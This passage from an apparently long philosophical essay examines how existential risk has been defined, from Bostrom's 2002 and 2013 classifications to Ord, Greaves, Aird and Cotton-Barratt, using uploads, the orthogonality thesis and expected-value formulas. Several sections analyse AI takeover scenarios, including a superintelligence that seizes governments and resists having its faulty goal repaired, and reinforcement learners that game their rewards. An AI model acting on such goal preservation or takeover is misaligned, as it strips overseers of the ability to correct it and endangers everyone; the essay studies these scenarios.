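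Bostrom says that a successful upload keeps its original values, so the egoist in the upload scenario was already an egoist before he was uploaded, when other people could still stop him. The scenario does not require a faulty copy or a decent person whom life in a computer makes cold. The gradual loss of values belongs to the evolutionary whimper, in which many uploads and machines compete. The upload scenario also does not depend on repeated self-improvement changing the upload's values, though one could reasonably worry about that too. Yudkowsky thought designers had to ensure that a machine's goals would survive drastic changes in its intelligence.

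Yudkowsky's account of selfishness suggests a difference between the upload and the machine. He argues that human selfishness is a complicated product of evolution, and that such things don't appear in computer programs by themselves. A machine will therefore be selfish only if something in its design makes it so, whereas an upload has a human mind and is as selfish as the person it came from. The machine is dangerous because it lacks nearly everything humans value, while the upload has a full set of human values, all from one person.

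This matters for the order of developing these technologies. Bostrom thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading, which nanotechnology would make much easier. He doesn't say whether it was. Anyone who preferred uploads because of their human values would still have to decide whose values those should be.

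### What makes a successor flawed

A superintelligence that works exactly as its makers intended can also produce a shriek if the small group that controls it has bad values.

Bostrom does not set out conditions for a flawed successor, but the machine, the upload and the small group all have mistaken or narrow goals and enough power to impose them on everybody, and nobody can undo the result. If any of these features is missing, the outcome may not count as a catastrophe.

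Suppose first that the upload who gets ahead is generous. She helps everyone else to upload and uses her power only to stop them from attacking one another. One mind still permanently controls the world, but its inhabitants can pursue nearly everything worth pursuing, so this outcome is not a shriek. She would be the tolerant kind of singleton that Bostrom describes. Yudkowsky imagined something similar, a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make harming people without their consent as impossible as breaking a law of physics, and would otherwise leave them free.

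Yudkowsky thought people objected to such a machine because they confused having absolute power with using it to rule others. Powerful humans tend to abuse their power, but he attributed this to evolution, which need not apply to a machine. It does apply to an upload, so people would have good reason to be nervous about even a generous one. There would have been an existential risk before she took over, because nobody could have been sure how she would behave. Good intentions would not be enough either, since Bostrom's intolerant world government may act on sincere ethical convictions.

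Suppose that the goals are bad but people can still correct them. A machine seizes control of the world's governments and pursues a faulty goal for ten years, until engineers repair the machine. However terrible those years were, this would be an endurable disaster, like Bostrom's ten-year Nazi-style empire.

A badly programmed superintelligence has a reason to stop anyone from repairing its goal, because once the goal changes, it will no longer pursue the old one. Yudkowsky therefore listed the preservation of current goals among the tendencies that designers should avoid. He thought programmers would almost certainly make errors, and he wanted to build a machine that would itself want to find and fix them. But he advised designers to assume that even one unrecoverable error would be too many.

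Finally, suppose nobody has overwhelming power. Bostrom thought it extremely unlikely that humans would die out in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability, which suggests that bad goals are much less dangerous in a mind without a great advantage. If many people uploaded at about the same time and improved at similar speeds, no single egoist could shape the whole future, and this shriek would not occur.

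The evolutionary whimper might still follow, though. Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which uploads with hobbies could lose to those that spend everything on growth. If somebody could enforce property rights almost perfectly across space, the hobbyists would keep what they had while their share of a growing total shrank. Whether that was a whimper would depend on how much of the future went to beings nobody now values. Without such enforcement, the hobbyists would probably lose what they had and go extinct. People also cannot rely on rivals to restrain one another. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that one unfriendly machine among millions could do humanity severe damage.

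### Would a superintelligence have to be moral?

All of this assumes that a very intelligent mind can have bad goals. If great intelligence always brought good goals, the machine would realize that its calculation was not worth a solar system, the upload would outgrow his egoism, and the small group's superintelligence would refuse to serve them. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts that if there are objective moral truths and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow those truths whatever its designers want.

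In 2002 Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence could have bad goals. A decade later he called the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, or supergoal. The basic reason, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is that being very good at finding means to an end does not guarantee any particular end, such as human welfare. The usual example is a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

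The most serious objection is that intelligent beings can think about their goals and change them. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who worry about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They imagine something like a human mind but more capable when they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, but they mean only skill at achieving a given goal when they say that it could have any goal. A chess program has plenty of that skill, but it has no information about the world beyond the board and is no threat to anyone. A mind with the wider kind of intelligence might well be dangerous, but it could also ask whether its goals were worth having. Humans brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was silly, and a superintelligence should be at least as able to do so.

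Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that the standard argument survives this criticism. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) explains how it might. A superintelligence may be able to reconsider its goals yet have no motive to do so. Dung compares such a superintelligence to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, making his team less likely to win, so given his present goal he should avoid the change. Similarly, a machine might write the world's best ethics papers and keep making paperclips, because it has no motive to act on them.

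This reply works well for a mind with one fixed final goal, but humans do not seem to be like that. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. That is hard to believe, given that hunger strikers have died for political causes. His other suggestion, that machines may differ from humans in this respect, is more plausible.

But it doesn't explain why an upload would stay selfish. An upload has a human psychology and could have centuries of extra time to reflect, so if reflection improves people, it should improve him. As some evidence that intelligence makes people better, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But Einstein and many of the others who left Germany were Jewish and in danger,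 so their leaving is weak evidence about the effects of intelligence. And even if cleverer people are usually better, the upload who gets ahead could be an exception.

Another argument comes from metaethics, which studies the nature of moral judgements. According to Dung, Häggström observed in 2018 that three assumptions together imply that a superintelligence must be moral: there are objective moral truths, we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. A superintelligence would know these truths and therefore want to act on them. In a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent towards the view that moral judgements motivate. Dung notes that people who hold the first view are more likely to reject the second, so fewer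 hold both than these figures might suggest.

Dung replies that the claim about motivation concerns what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it. Philosophers who think moral judgements must motivate usually accept that such a person could exist, but they say he is not sincerely judging that he ought to do what he advises. They could say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing wrong while turning people into paperclips, but that would not stop it from killing people.

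Some critics think that intelligence and values are connected in practice, even if they could be separated in principle. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. He draws partly on evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung again answers that understanding morality is different from caring about it, but this reply is weaker here if responding to a moral consideration includes being moved by it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate, whereas in living things they evolved together. That may be true, but values that evolved alongside intelligence can still be bad, as the selfish upload's are.

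The calculator example looks dated and is probably a poor guide to how a mistake would happen. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we cannot simply assume that a superintelligence would understand morality or human instructions so poorly, and points out that current systems are already much less prone to exploit badly worded requests. But the paper accepts that machines may acquire somewhat mistaken goals in training and that people may fail to notice.

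Dung's evidence from existing machines comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain more of a numerical reward. Researchers can train systems to excel at earning almost any kind of reward, including pointless ones. Some programs trained to play video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended, and they don't stop as they become more skilled. Dung does not know whether the same is true of the much wider abilities a superintelligence would need. If a system could acquire those abilities only by training on certain kinds of reward, that would limit the goals it could have.

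In Bostrom's argument, there is an existential risk if, as far as anyone knows, a superintelligence might have bad goals and the power to impose them. The argument does not require bad goals to be common or all goals to be equally likely. To remove the risk, critics would have to show that a superintelligence would almost certainly reflect and improve, not just that it could.

If they succeeded, a superintelligence might still end the human species because that was the right thing to do. Müller and Cannon think we should probably not call this possibility a risk, and Dung thinks we probably ought not to resist it. The 2002 definition is species-neutral, so it is compatible with both views.

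## The 2013 revision: "humanity" without the species, and flawed realization

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013, revised both the definition and the classification of existential risks. It defines an existential risk as a danger that intelligent life from Earth will suffer "premature extinction" or permanently lose most of its "potential for desirable future development". It cites the 2002 paper for this definition, although the definition there does not include the words "premature" and "desirable". Bostrom (2009), a chapter on the future of humanity, still used the old wording. Bostrom (2011), *The concept of existential risk*, announced an improved classification two years before the journal published one.

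"Premature" incorporates the exception Bostrom made in 2002 for a civilization that realizes a good part of its potential before the universe runs down, an ending he now calls an existential success. "Desirable" excludes potential that nobody should want to realize, such as the potential to fill the galaxy with prisons. He does not say which developments are desirable, but for most of the article he assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place.

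Bostrom also redrew the grid of risks. An existential risk must now affect all or almost all future generations, and it must be "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. In the 2002 grid, the test was whether people could still live as they aspired to, which the contented subjects of *Brave New World* might pass. Their quality of life may not have fallen either, unless one compares it with the better life they could have had. Bostrom evidently intends that comparison, since he says all four of his new classes would be crushing.

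### Technological maturity and the new classes

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never gets to technological maturity |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but with a dismal flaw that nobody can put right |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and something later ruins them for good |

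Technological maturity replaces posthumanity as the dividing line. It means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. Bostrom expects a mature civilization to be able to settle space with self-replicating probes, alter human biology and build artificial minds that are both sentient and superintelligent. It does not have to do any of these things, only to be able to do them quickly and easily. He thinks losing the chance of maturity would be an enormous loss, because mature technology would produce more value from each unit of matter and energy and bring far more of both within reach.

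The 2013 revision is more favorable to people who would rather stay human. Under the 2002 definition, a world that never became posthuman was a crunch, however happy its inhabitants were. Suppose the people of the common-sense utopia described earlier learn to do everything on Bostrom's list and then decide not to change their own bodies and minds. They are technologically mature, so they have not stagnated, and their future is a catastrophe only if they have given up most of the value they could have realized. A total utilitarian who counts simulated lives would say they have, but others could disagree.

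The new dividing line also affects Bostrom's old worry that posthuman technology might be too difficult to develop. If no civilization could develop it, the feasible maximum is lower than transhumanists hoped, and humanity could reach maturity without the technology.

Bostrom describes three forms of permanent stagnation, in which civilization collapses and never recovers, levels off far below maturity, or collapses repeatedly. Levelling off might require an unshakeable world regime like the one he imagined in 2002. Repeated collapse needs an unusual cause, strong enough to destroy civilization every time but never strong enough to kill everyone. The longer the cycle continues, the more likely humanity is to end it by either reaching maturity or dying out.

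In a footnote he concedes that the cycles would not go on forever but would end in extinction. The same is true of any stagnation, since a humanity confined to Earth would probably not outlast the planet's habitability, which he estimates will last perhaps another billion years. On a strict reading of the definitions, every permanent stagnation is therefore also a case of human extinction before maturity. The classes stay separate only if "survives" means surviving for a very long time.

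The new classes handle gradual extinction more tidily. A bang had to be sudden, so the 2002 list had no place for a population that dwindled to nothing over thousands of years. The 2013 class "human extinction" covers extinction at any speed.

### Why "humanity" need not mean *Homo sapiens*

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and this time he explains why. He sees nothing to suggest that the boundaries of a biological species match "what we have reason to value". Humans might evolve, or use technology to change themselves, until they no longer belonged to the same biological species as people today. This need not be a catastrophe in any sense, and it might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

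One of those criteria is the ability to interbreed. Suppose that in a thousand years everyone carries an extra chromosome that protects them from cancer but prevents them from having children with anyone who lacks it. They would be a new species by this criterion, but their friendships, jokes and music might be much like ours, and it is hard to see what anyone would mourn.

The example supports Bostrom's narrow claim that membership of a biological species is the wrong thing to protect. Some distinctively human traits could still be worth protecting, and he does not deny this. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that a future without human love or humour would have lost most of its value.

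His examples in the article are also of people who change, so they don't settle the question the 2002 paper raised about successors that people build. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page that accompanied the article, answers it. Choosing to "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines" would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, although it might be if the new beings' quality of life were far inferior to ours. This test concerns only how well the successors live, so machines that had seized the planet could pass it, even though the phrase "replace ourselves" suggests that humans would choose their replacement.

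Bostrom adds that permanently preventing any such change in human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Whether it would be one depends on how the change was prevented and what was lost. A world government that stopped technological progress to keep people as they are would cause permanent stagnation, which his definitions count as a catastrophe regardless of one's view of human enhancement. A government that let the technology mature but banned its use on people would cause a catastrophe only if humanity lost most of its possible value as a result.

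### When every human is dead and "humanity" survives

A footnote explains that "intelligent" may mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. This definition excludes the chimpanzees that Torres imagined surviving a volcanic winter, unless the capacities of their distant descendants count. Machines could qualify even if they feel nothing.

Under the new definitions, the calculator that kills everybody belongs to humanity, since it came from Earth and is clearly capable of science and technology. It is less clear that a single machine with nobody to teach can have cumulative culture, but it can store its results and build on them, and it could make copies of itself to teach.

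The machine has probably also reached technological maturity. Bostrom says in another footnote that a civilization of superintelligent machines would already count as mature if it could rapidly invent the relevant technologies. Under his definitions, then, humanity has survived and matured, and its only failure is that it spends all its resources on a calculation. A machine that kills every human and reaches maturity is therefore a case of flawed realization, and "human extinction" has not occurred.

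By the same reasoning, a scenario in which a less intelligent machine kills everybody and then never develops further now counts as permanent stagnation, though it fit none of the 2002 classes.

Few people would guess this definition from the name "human extinction", and Bostrom does not follow it consistently himself. Soon after defining humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, he discusses whether a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth to replace "an extinct humanity", although his definition would count that species as humanity too. His reasoning is still sensible. Such a species might never evolve, particularly if the disaster also killed the great apes. If it did evolve, it might lack the qualities that we have reason to value, because intelligence may be necessary for a good future but is not sufficient.

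*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that someone who cared only about the survival of the civilization that humans began would have no reason to work on AI alignment, the attempt to make machines pursue the goals people intend. An AI takeover could kill every human and leave that civilization running. The essay also describes a superintelligence that creates a nearly worthless world but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as people have conserved giant pandas.

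Other writers on AI have kept the biological meaning. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the 2013 definition but uses "humanity" instead, because most of the literature and public debate concerns harm to humans. It mistakenly describes Bostrom's definition as covering all sentient beings rather than intelligent life. Cows are sentient but do not develop science, and the calculator may be intelligent without being sentient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classes the biological extinction of humans as existential because it assumes this would also end humanity's prospects. It says that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

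### Dismal, irremediable and possibly unconscious

Bostrom calls a flaw irremediable if nobody could feasibly fix it later, and dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realized. He still gives no percentage, but half is not a small part, so a future that permanently lost half of that value would presumably not qualify.

He divides flawed realizations into two kinds. In an unconsummated realization, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. His main example is a future in which machines replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience. Their civilization might be extremely rich and capable and yet, "in a relevant sense", have no inhabitants to enjoy the wealth.

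This is Leslie's old fear about computers, but Bostrom builds it into a definition that counts the computers as members of humanity. He accepts that intelligent life has survived but says its survival is worth very little. He qualifies even this with "arguably", since some people may think that knowledge or beauty has value when nobody experiences it.

Milder versions of the example are harder to judge. The successors might be conscious but far fewer than the available resources could support, or far less happy than they could have been. They might be numerous and very happy but lack some other crucial ingredient of the best futures, which Bostrom does not name. He suggests in a footnote that the flaw could also lie outside the successors' own lives. If it is important to help wild animals that suffer, a mature civilization that failed to do so could count as a flawed realization.

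Whether a future is dismal depends on the whole of it. A newly mature civilization would control a single planet and perhaps some of its neighbours. Because nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually obtain. How well it uses resources later therefore matters far more than how well it starts. Bostrom describes a delay of several million years as "brief". A civilization that wasted its first million years and then flourished for ten billion would have lost a ten-thousandth of its time and a much smaller share of its resources.

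This differs sharply from Bostrom's remark in 2002 that a delay of eighty years might be a shriek if what matters most is that people now alive become posthuman. Bostrom now argues that we should take the long view even if morality concerns only particular people, because individuals in a mature civilization might live for as long as their resources lasted. But only people still alive when civilization matures would benefit.

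### How the whimpers divide

The other kind of flawed realization is ephemeral. Humanity uses its mature technology well at first, but it reached maturity in a way that dooms it to decline. For example, it might have missed its last chance to form a singleton and split into rival factions that nobody can reunite. Competition among machine minds might then destroy everything of value, or rival settlers might use up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

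These are the evolutionary whimpers of 2002. The other whimper, conquest by aliens, belongs to subsequent ruination, because a civilization can do everything right and still meet a stronger enemy. Bostrom does not match the old classes to the new ones, but his definitions and examples suggest the following:

| Future | 2002 class | 2013 class |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction |
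| Civilization collapses and never recovers | Crunch | Permanent stagnation |
| People master every technology but choose to remain human | Crunch | Flawed realization or no catastrophe |
| A selfish upload takes over the world | Shriek | Flawed realization (unconsummated) |
| A mature machine kills everyone and pursues a faulty goal | Bang and shriek | Flawed realization (unconsummated) |
| Competition destroys what people value | Whimper | Flawed realization (ephemeral) |
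| Aliens conquer a flourishing civilization | Whimper | Subsequent ruination |

The whimpers differ in whether the decline was already inevitable when humanity reached maturity. This can be hard to tell from the decline itself. If a civil war ruins a mature civilization after a million years, the class depends on whether the civilization could have avoided the war, and historians might disagree about that.

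Bostrom draws the line there because people alive today may be able to influence how humanity reaches maturity, but not what happens to it afterwards. He also thinks subsequent ruination is fairly unlikely. No disaster on one planet could destroy a civilization spread over many, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee threats. The main danger would be intelligent adversaries from outside, either aliens or whoever is running the simulation, if we live in one. The probability of subsequent ruination still matters today, because preventing extinction is worth less if ruin is likely to follow.

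### A catastrophe that might be good

Human extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive classes, so two people who disagree about everything in ethics could still agree, given the facts, that humanity had died out before reaching maturity. Flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. Bostrom compares "existential risk" in this respect to "democracy", a term that partly evaluates what it describes. People can agree that a black hole is not a democracy without a theory of politics, but some actual governments are harder to classify. He similarly expects general agreement that a small, miserable population in a ruined ecosystem, with powerful technology it never uses, would be a dismally flawed outcome.

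In 2002, whether extinction counted as an existential disaster depended partly on values, since humanity's voluntary extinction would have been no disaster if Silenus was right. Bostrom's 2013 definition counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even though some theories of value might regard a few of them as relatively benign. Premature voluntary extinction would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if Silenus was right.

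In the 2013 revision, an existential catastrophe no longer has to be bad, all things considered. Bostrom observes that one catastrophe might be beneficial if it prevented another that was worse and otherwise certain. For example, extinction might well be preferable if the only alternative were an everlasting world of torture. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement in the article that a risk is by nature something people evaluate negatively. He probably means that extinction is bad under his assumptions, and under most others, but not by definition.

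A flawed realization can also be good in absolute terms, since "dismally" is relative to what might have been. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵⁴ years of human-like experience if future minds run mostly on computers. A future that realized a billionth of this would surely be dismal by his standard, yet it would contain 10⁴⁵ years of experience, compared with 10¹⁸ for a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. If those lives were happy, a total utilitarian would have to call the flawed future a catastrophe and also prefer it, by a factor of 10²⁷, to a billion good years on Earth.

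Defining extinction without reference to its value makes it easier to agree on whether it has happened, but it creates a problem for maxipok, which Bostrom repeats in almost the same words. That rule, to make an existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible, is sensible only if such catastrophes are nearly always bad. The definition no longer guarantees this, so he has to argue for it separately. Besides utilitarianism, he appeals to the preferences that a catastrophe would frustrate, to duties towards ancestors and descendants, and to the philosopher Robert Adams's idea of humanity's future as a shared project.

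### The genie and the value of keeping options open

People who don't know which futures are good can't be sure which ones are flawed realizations. Bostrom treats this uncertainty much as he treats uncertainty about facts. A cave that may contain a hungry lion is risky to enter, even if it turns out to be empty. Similarly, suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effect, and people don't know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. They are sure the event would not be good but unsure whether it would be bad, so they have a reason to prevent it. An existential risk can therefore exist even when people know exactly what will happen and are uncertain only about its value.

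This extends the concept considerably. Suppose everyone knew that a plan to fill the galaxy with copies of a single blissful mind would work and that the copies would be conscious. Some moral theories would rank the result among the best possible futures, while others would regard nearly all the copies as redundant. As long as people could reasonably hold either view, carrying out the plan would be an existential risk, even if the copies were in fact as valuable as anything could be.

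The biodiversity example is unusually easy, however, because nothing counts in favour of the event. Replacing humans with happier beings might be wonderful or terrible, and so might permanently forbidding it. Moral uncertainty makes both choices existential risks, but it alone doesn't determine which we should fear more.

Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that, unlike the programmers of the calculator, makes no mistakes and offers humanity any future it wishes for. He also supposes that everyone agrees on the wish. A serious existential risk would remain, because people might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was in fact dismally flawed.

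His answer is to keep options open. We may be confused about what has value, and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes, so he thinks we should preserve and improve our ability to recognize value and steer towards it. He wants humanity to gain much more intelligence, better judgement, a much greater ability to solve global coordination problems, and far more technology and resources, without its values becoming corrupt on the way. Once humanity had secured that position, it would have plenty of time to think, since on his figures it would lose almost nothing by deliberating for a few million years.

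In his view, humanity has to keep moving towards maturity rather than stay as it is until it knows better. He compares its present condition to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time or drift through space for a very long time, but it cannot hover for long, because it will crash when its fuel runs out. He also thinks the fastest route to maturity may not be the safest. If a technology that allows any individual to cause immense destruction arrives before people have learned to coordinate, civilization may not last.

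The hardest of his conditions to check is that values should not become corrupt. People who enhanced their minds over many generations would probably approve of what they had become, but this would be weak evidence that their values had improved, since the citizens of *Brave New World* approve of themselves too. To tell whether their values had improved or decayed, the enhanced people would already need some of the understanding of value that they had kept their options open to acquire.

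## Later definitions: whose potential counts, and how its loss is measured

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord didn't mean to limit the definition to the human species, though his wording, unlike Bostrom's, seems to. In a passage that Michael Aird quotes in his 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, Ord explains that he chose the word "humanity" because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and can examine the world and decide to do what is best. He wants the word to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans might give rise to.

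The calculator that takes the solar system apart belongs to humanity under Bostrom's 2013 definition because it is capable of science and technology. But it isn't a moral agent in Ord's sense, because no argument about the worth of human lives would change what it does. If it kills everyone, humanity survives in a dismal form under Bostrom's definition and ends under Ord's, though both would call the result an existential catastrophe. A machine that writes excellent papers on ethics but keeps making paperclips is harder to classify, since it understands moral arguments. Ord would probably exclude it, because he describes what would be lost with humanity as an "upwards force", a capacity to push towards what is best.

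A being might have that capacity yet get nothing out of its own life. Ord adds that the value of what humans do depends partly on how it affects non-humans, so Aird expands the definition to cover the potential of humanity or its descendants "to cause morally valuable outcomes". A society of unfeeling machines that looked after animals for a billion years would fulfill some of that potential.

Aird also considered leaving humanity out of the definition and defining existential catastrophe as the loss of potential value anywhere in the universe. He decided against it because moral agents unrelated to humans may exist on other planets, or may evolve on Earth after humans die out or leave. If they were going to make good use of this part of the universe, the extinction of humanity and all its descendants might not count as a catastrophe. Under Aird's preferred definition, an existential catastrophe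 could turn out not to be very bad if such agents made good use of the universe in our place. He accepts this, partly to stay close to the established definitions, and doubts that the possibility of such agents should much affect how strongly we value reducing existential risk.

### Intelligence and feeling

Greaves gives two reasons why the extinction of humans would be worse than that of another species. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most animals, and their intelligence has let them increase their numbers and living standards enormously and may one day let them settle other planets. Anything else with both properties could replace humans without a catastrophe, whether people had built it or it had evolved from a competitor. She therefore defines the relevant kind of extinction as the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

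In a note, she goes further and says that large numbers of beings living well throughout the long future matters more fundamentally, and that whoever is in charge need not be one of them. If an AI that felt nothing took over and humans died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create many other beings with good lives. If those beings were something like contented cattle, the AI would be intelligent and the cattle sentient, but nothing would be both. Intelligent, sentient life would have died out, though the future might still be good. Her definition of extinction is only a step in her argument, and she ends up preferring a definition based on value, which avoids this difficulty.

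Going strictly by their wording, the three authors disagree about which successors would count as humanity's survival:

| Who remains | Bostrom (2013) | Ord | Greaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever machines that feel nothing and ignore morality | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| Clever machines that feel nothing but act on moral reasons | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| Happy, clever machines that ignore morality | Survives | Ends | Survives |
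| An unrelated species, clever and sentient, that evolves much later | Survives | Ends | Survives |

The happy machines that ignore morality are the most awkward case for Ord. They might live very well for billions of years, and it would be odd to call that the destruction of nearly everything worth having. He could reply that such beings would have no reason to care about anyone else, and that a good future without moral agents would depend on luck.

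In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calls it a mistake to group AI takeover with other risks of human extinction. Humans would survive some takeovers, and even if they did not, AI agents would continue civilization. He sees the stakes as "which civilisation continues", and considers it an open question how good or bad the AI agents' civilization would be.

*My take on What We Owe the Future*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland (elifland 2022), quotes this passage and accepts that not every takeover would kill everybody. Lifland thinks this makes little practical difference, because a machine might value many different things, and pursuing most of them to the limit would produce a world almost worthless by human standards. He therefore gave a civilization run by misaligned AI at least a 95 per cent chance of being bad. MacAskill put the chance of a misaligned takeover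 this century at 3 per cent, and Lifland put it at 35 per cent. They could agree on the definition of an existential catastrophe and still disagree about how often a takeover would be one.

### A slim chance of recovery

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, with no possibility of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody starves. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though the regime's takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition puts the catastrophe at the takeover, which is surely right.

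They then change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping, and Bostrom's definition no longer gives a clear answer. Calling the takeover an existential catastrophe is odd if people later escape and recover, because the loss was not permanent. But denying that it was one is also odd, because people would have had the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Suppose the future of a free humanity has an expected value of 100, and the future under the regime is worth nothing unless humanity regains its freedom, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The regime's takeover then reduces expected value from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe even if the rebels eventually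 win.

If the regime instead finds and closes the last loophole, expected value falls from 1 to 0. They count this as a second existential catastrophe because it removes nearly everything that was left, though the loss is only about a hundredth as large as in the first. A victory for the rebels would raise expected value from 1 back to 100. They call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and use "existential hope" for the chance of one happening. If neither was inevitable, the origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe, and the rise of intelligence perhaps was too.

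Measuring each loss against what remained just before it can overlook the combined effect of several smaller losses. Ten misfortunes in a row, each destroying a fifth of the remaining expected value, would leave only about 11 per cent of the original. If "a large fraction" means at least half, none of the ten would be an existential catastrophe by itself. The total loss would count as one only if the whole series were treated as a single event.

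### What "potential" could mean

Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves tries to settle the question and argues that expected value is the only satisfactory reading of "potential".

If potential were the value of the best future still possible, even extinction would destroy none of it, because hardly anything makes a good future strictly impossible. A random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity after extinction. Counting only realistic possibilities avoids this problem but already brings in probabilities. It also leaves out the regime with a 1 per cent chance of escape, which seems bad enough to be an existential catastrophe even though a realistic route to the best future remains.

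Ord considers another proposal, which defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. Greaves objects that people fear many of these scenarios because they don't expect anyone to follow that course. The problem is especially clear for flawed successors. If the calculator counts as part of humanity, as it does under Bostrom's definition, its best possible course would be to stop calculating and fill the galaxy with flourishing life. Under this proposal, the calculator's takeover might therefore destroy no potential, even if it never takes that course.

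That leaves the ordinary expected value of the future, with every possible outcome weighted by its actual probability. Greaves thinks the definition would be less confusing if it said "expected value" instead of "potential". One reason to keep "potential" is that it lets us distinguish destroying humanity's potential from keeping it but never using it well, as Aird does in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. A civilization that could do wonderful things but seems very likely to waste its opportunities has a low expected value, but may still have great potential. Whether that difference matters depends on whether the civilization could be persuaded to change.

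### Value lost in fact and value lost in expectation

A simpler definition would count any event that in fact causes the loss of most of the future's value. Nobody could then be certain that a catastrophe had happened, because even the most secure dictatorship might fall. Trivial events would also qualify. For example, helping a stranger across the road slightly changes when he gets home and so, perhaps, which children he has, and one of his descendants might become such a dictator. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help an existential catastrophe, but she doesn't consider this a serious problem, since nobody could have known and refusing to help was just as likely to end badly.

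Her own preference is for expected value, which she makes precise roughly as follows. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

E is the expected value of the future on the present evidence, E(C) is what it would be if the event happened, and E(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct at once but painlessly. α is the fraction that counts as large. She suggests 90 per cent but says 50 would also be reasonable, because the concept is vague. Comparing the loss with extinction removes the need for an absolute zero of value. It also keeps the happiness of distant aliens out of the calculation, since they would be just as happy either way.

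Using extinction as the benchmark assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. For anyone who denies this, the formula picks out the wrong events, and Greaves says they would need a different benchmark.

The phrase "if the event happened" also needs clarifying. A dictatorship might use AI to make its rule permanent, with only the inner circle knowing. Everyone else would keep hoping for a revolution until they learned the truth years later. The discovery would sharply lower their estimate of the future's value, but it wouldn't make the future any worse. To avoid calling the discovery a catastrophe, Greaves counts only what an event would cause, not what it would merely be evidence of.

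She adds that the loss should be permanent. Otherwise the definition would include a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies without successors, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. She excludes the case because the realistic dangers all lower the value of the whole future, and she thinks it useful to concentrate on those. This is a reason of convenience, and someone who cares mainly about suffering might well prefer a definition that includes the case.

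### Four successors

Suppose that, if no machine takes over, the future will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances, so its expected value is 50. Let 0 be the value of immediate and painless extinction. Now consider four possible successors, each of which would take over for good:

| What the successor delivers | Change in expected value | Change in the best attainable future |
|---|---|---|
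| 40 for certain | From 50 to 40, a loss of 20% | From 100 to 40, a loss of 60% |
| 1 for certain | From 50 to 1, a loss of 98% | From 100 to 1, a loss of 99% |
| 80 for certain | From 50 to 80, a gain of 60% | From 100 to 80, a loss of 20% |
| 100 with a 10% chance, otherwise 0 | From 50 to 10, a loss of 80% | No change |

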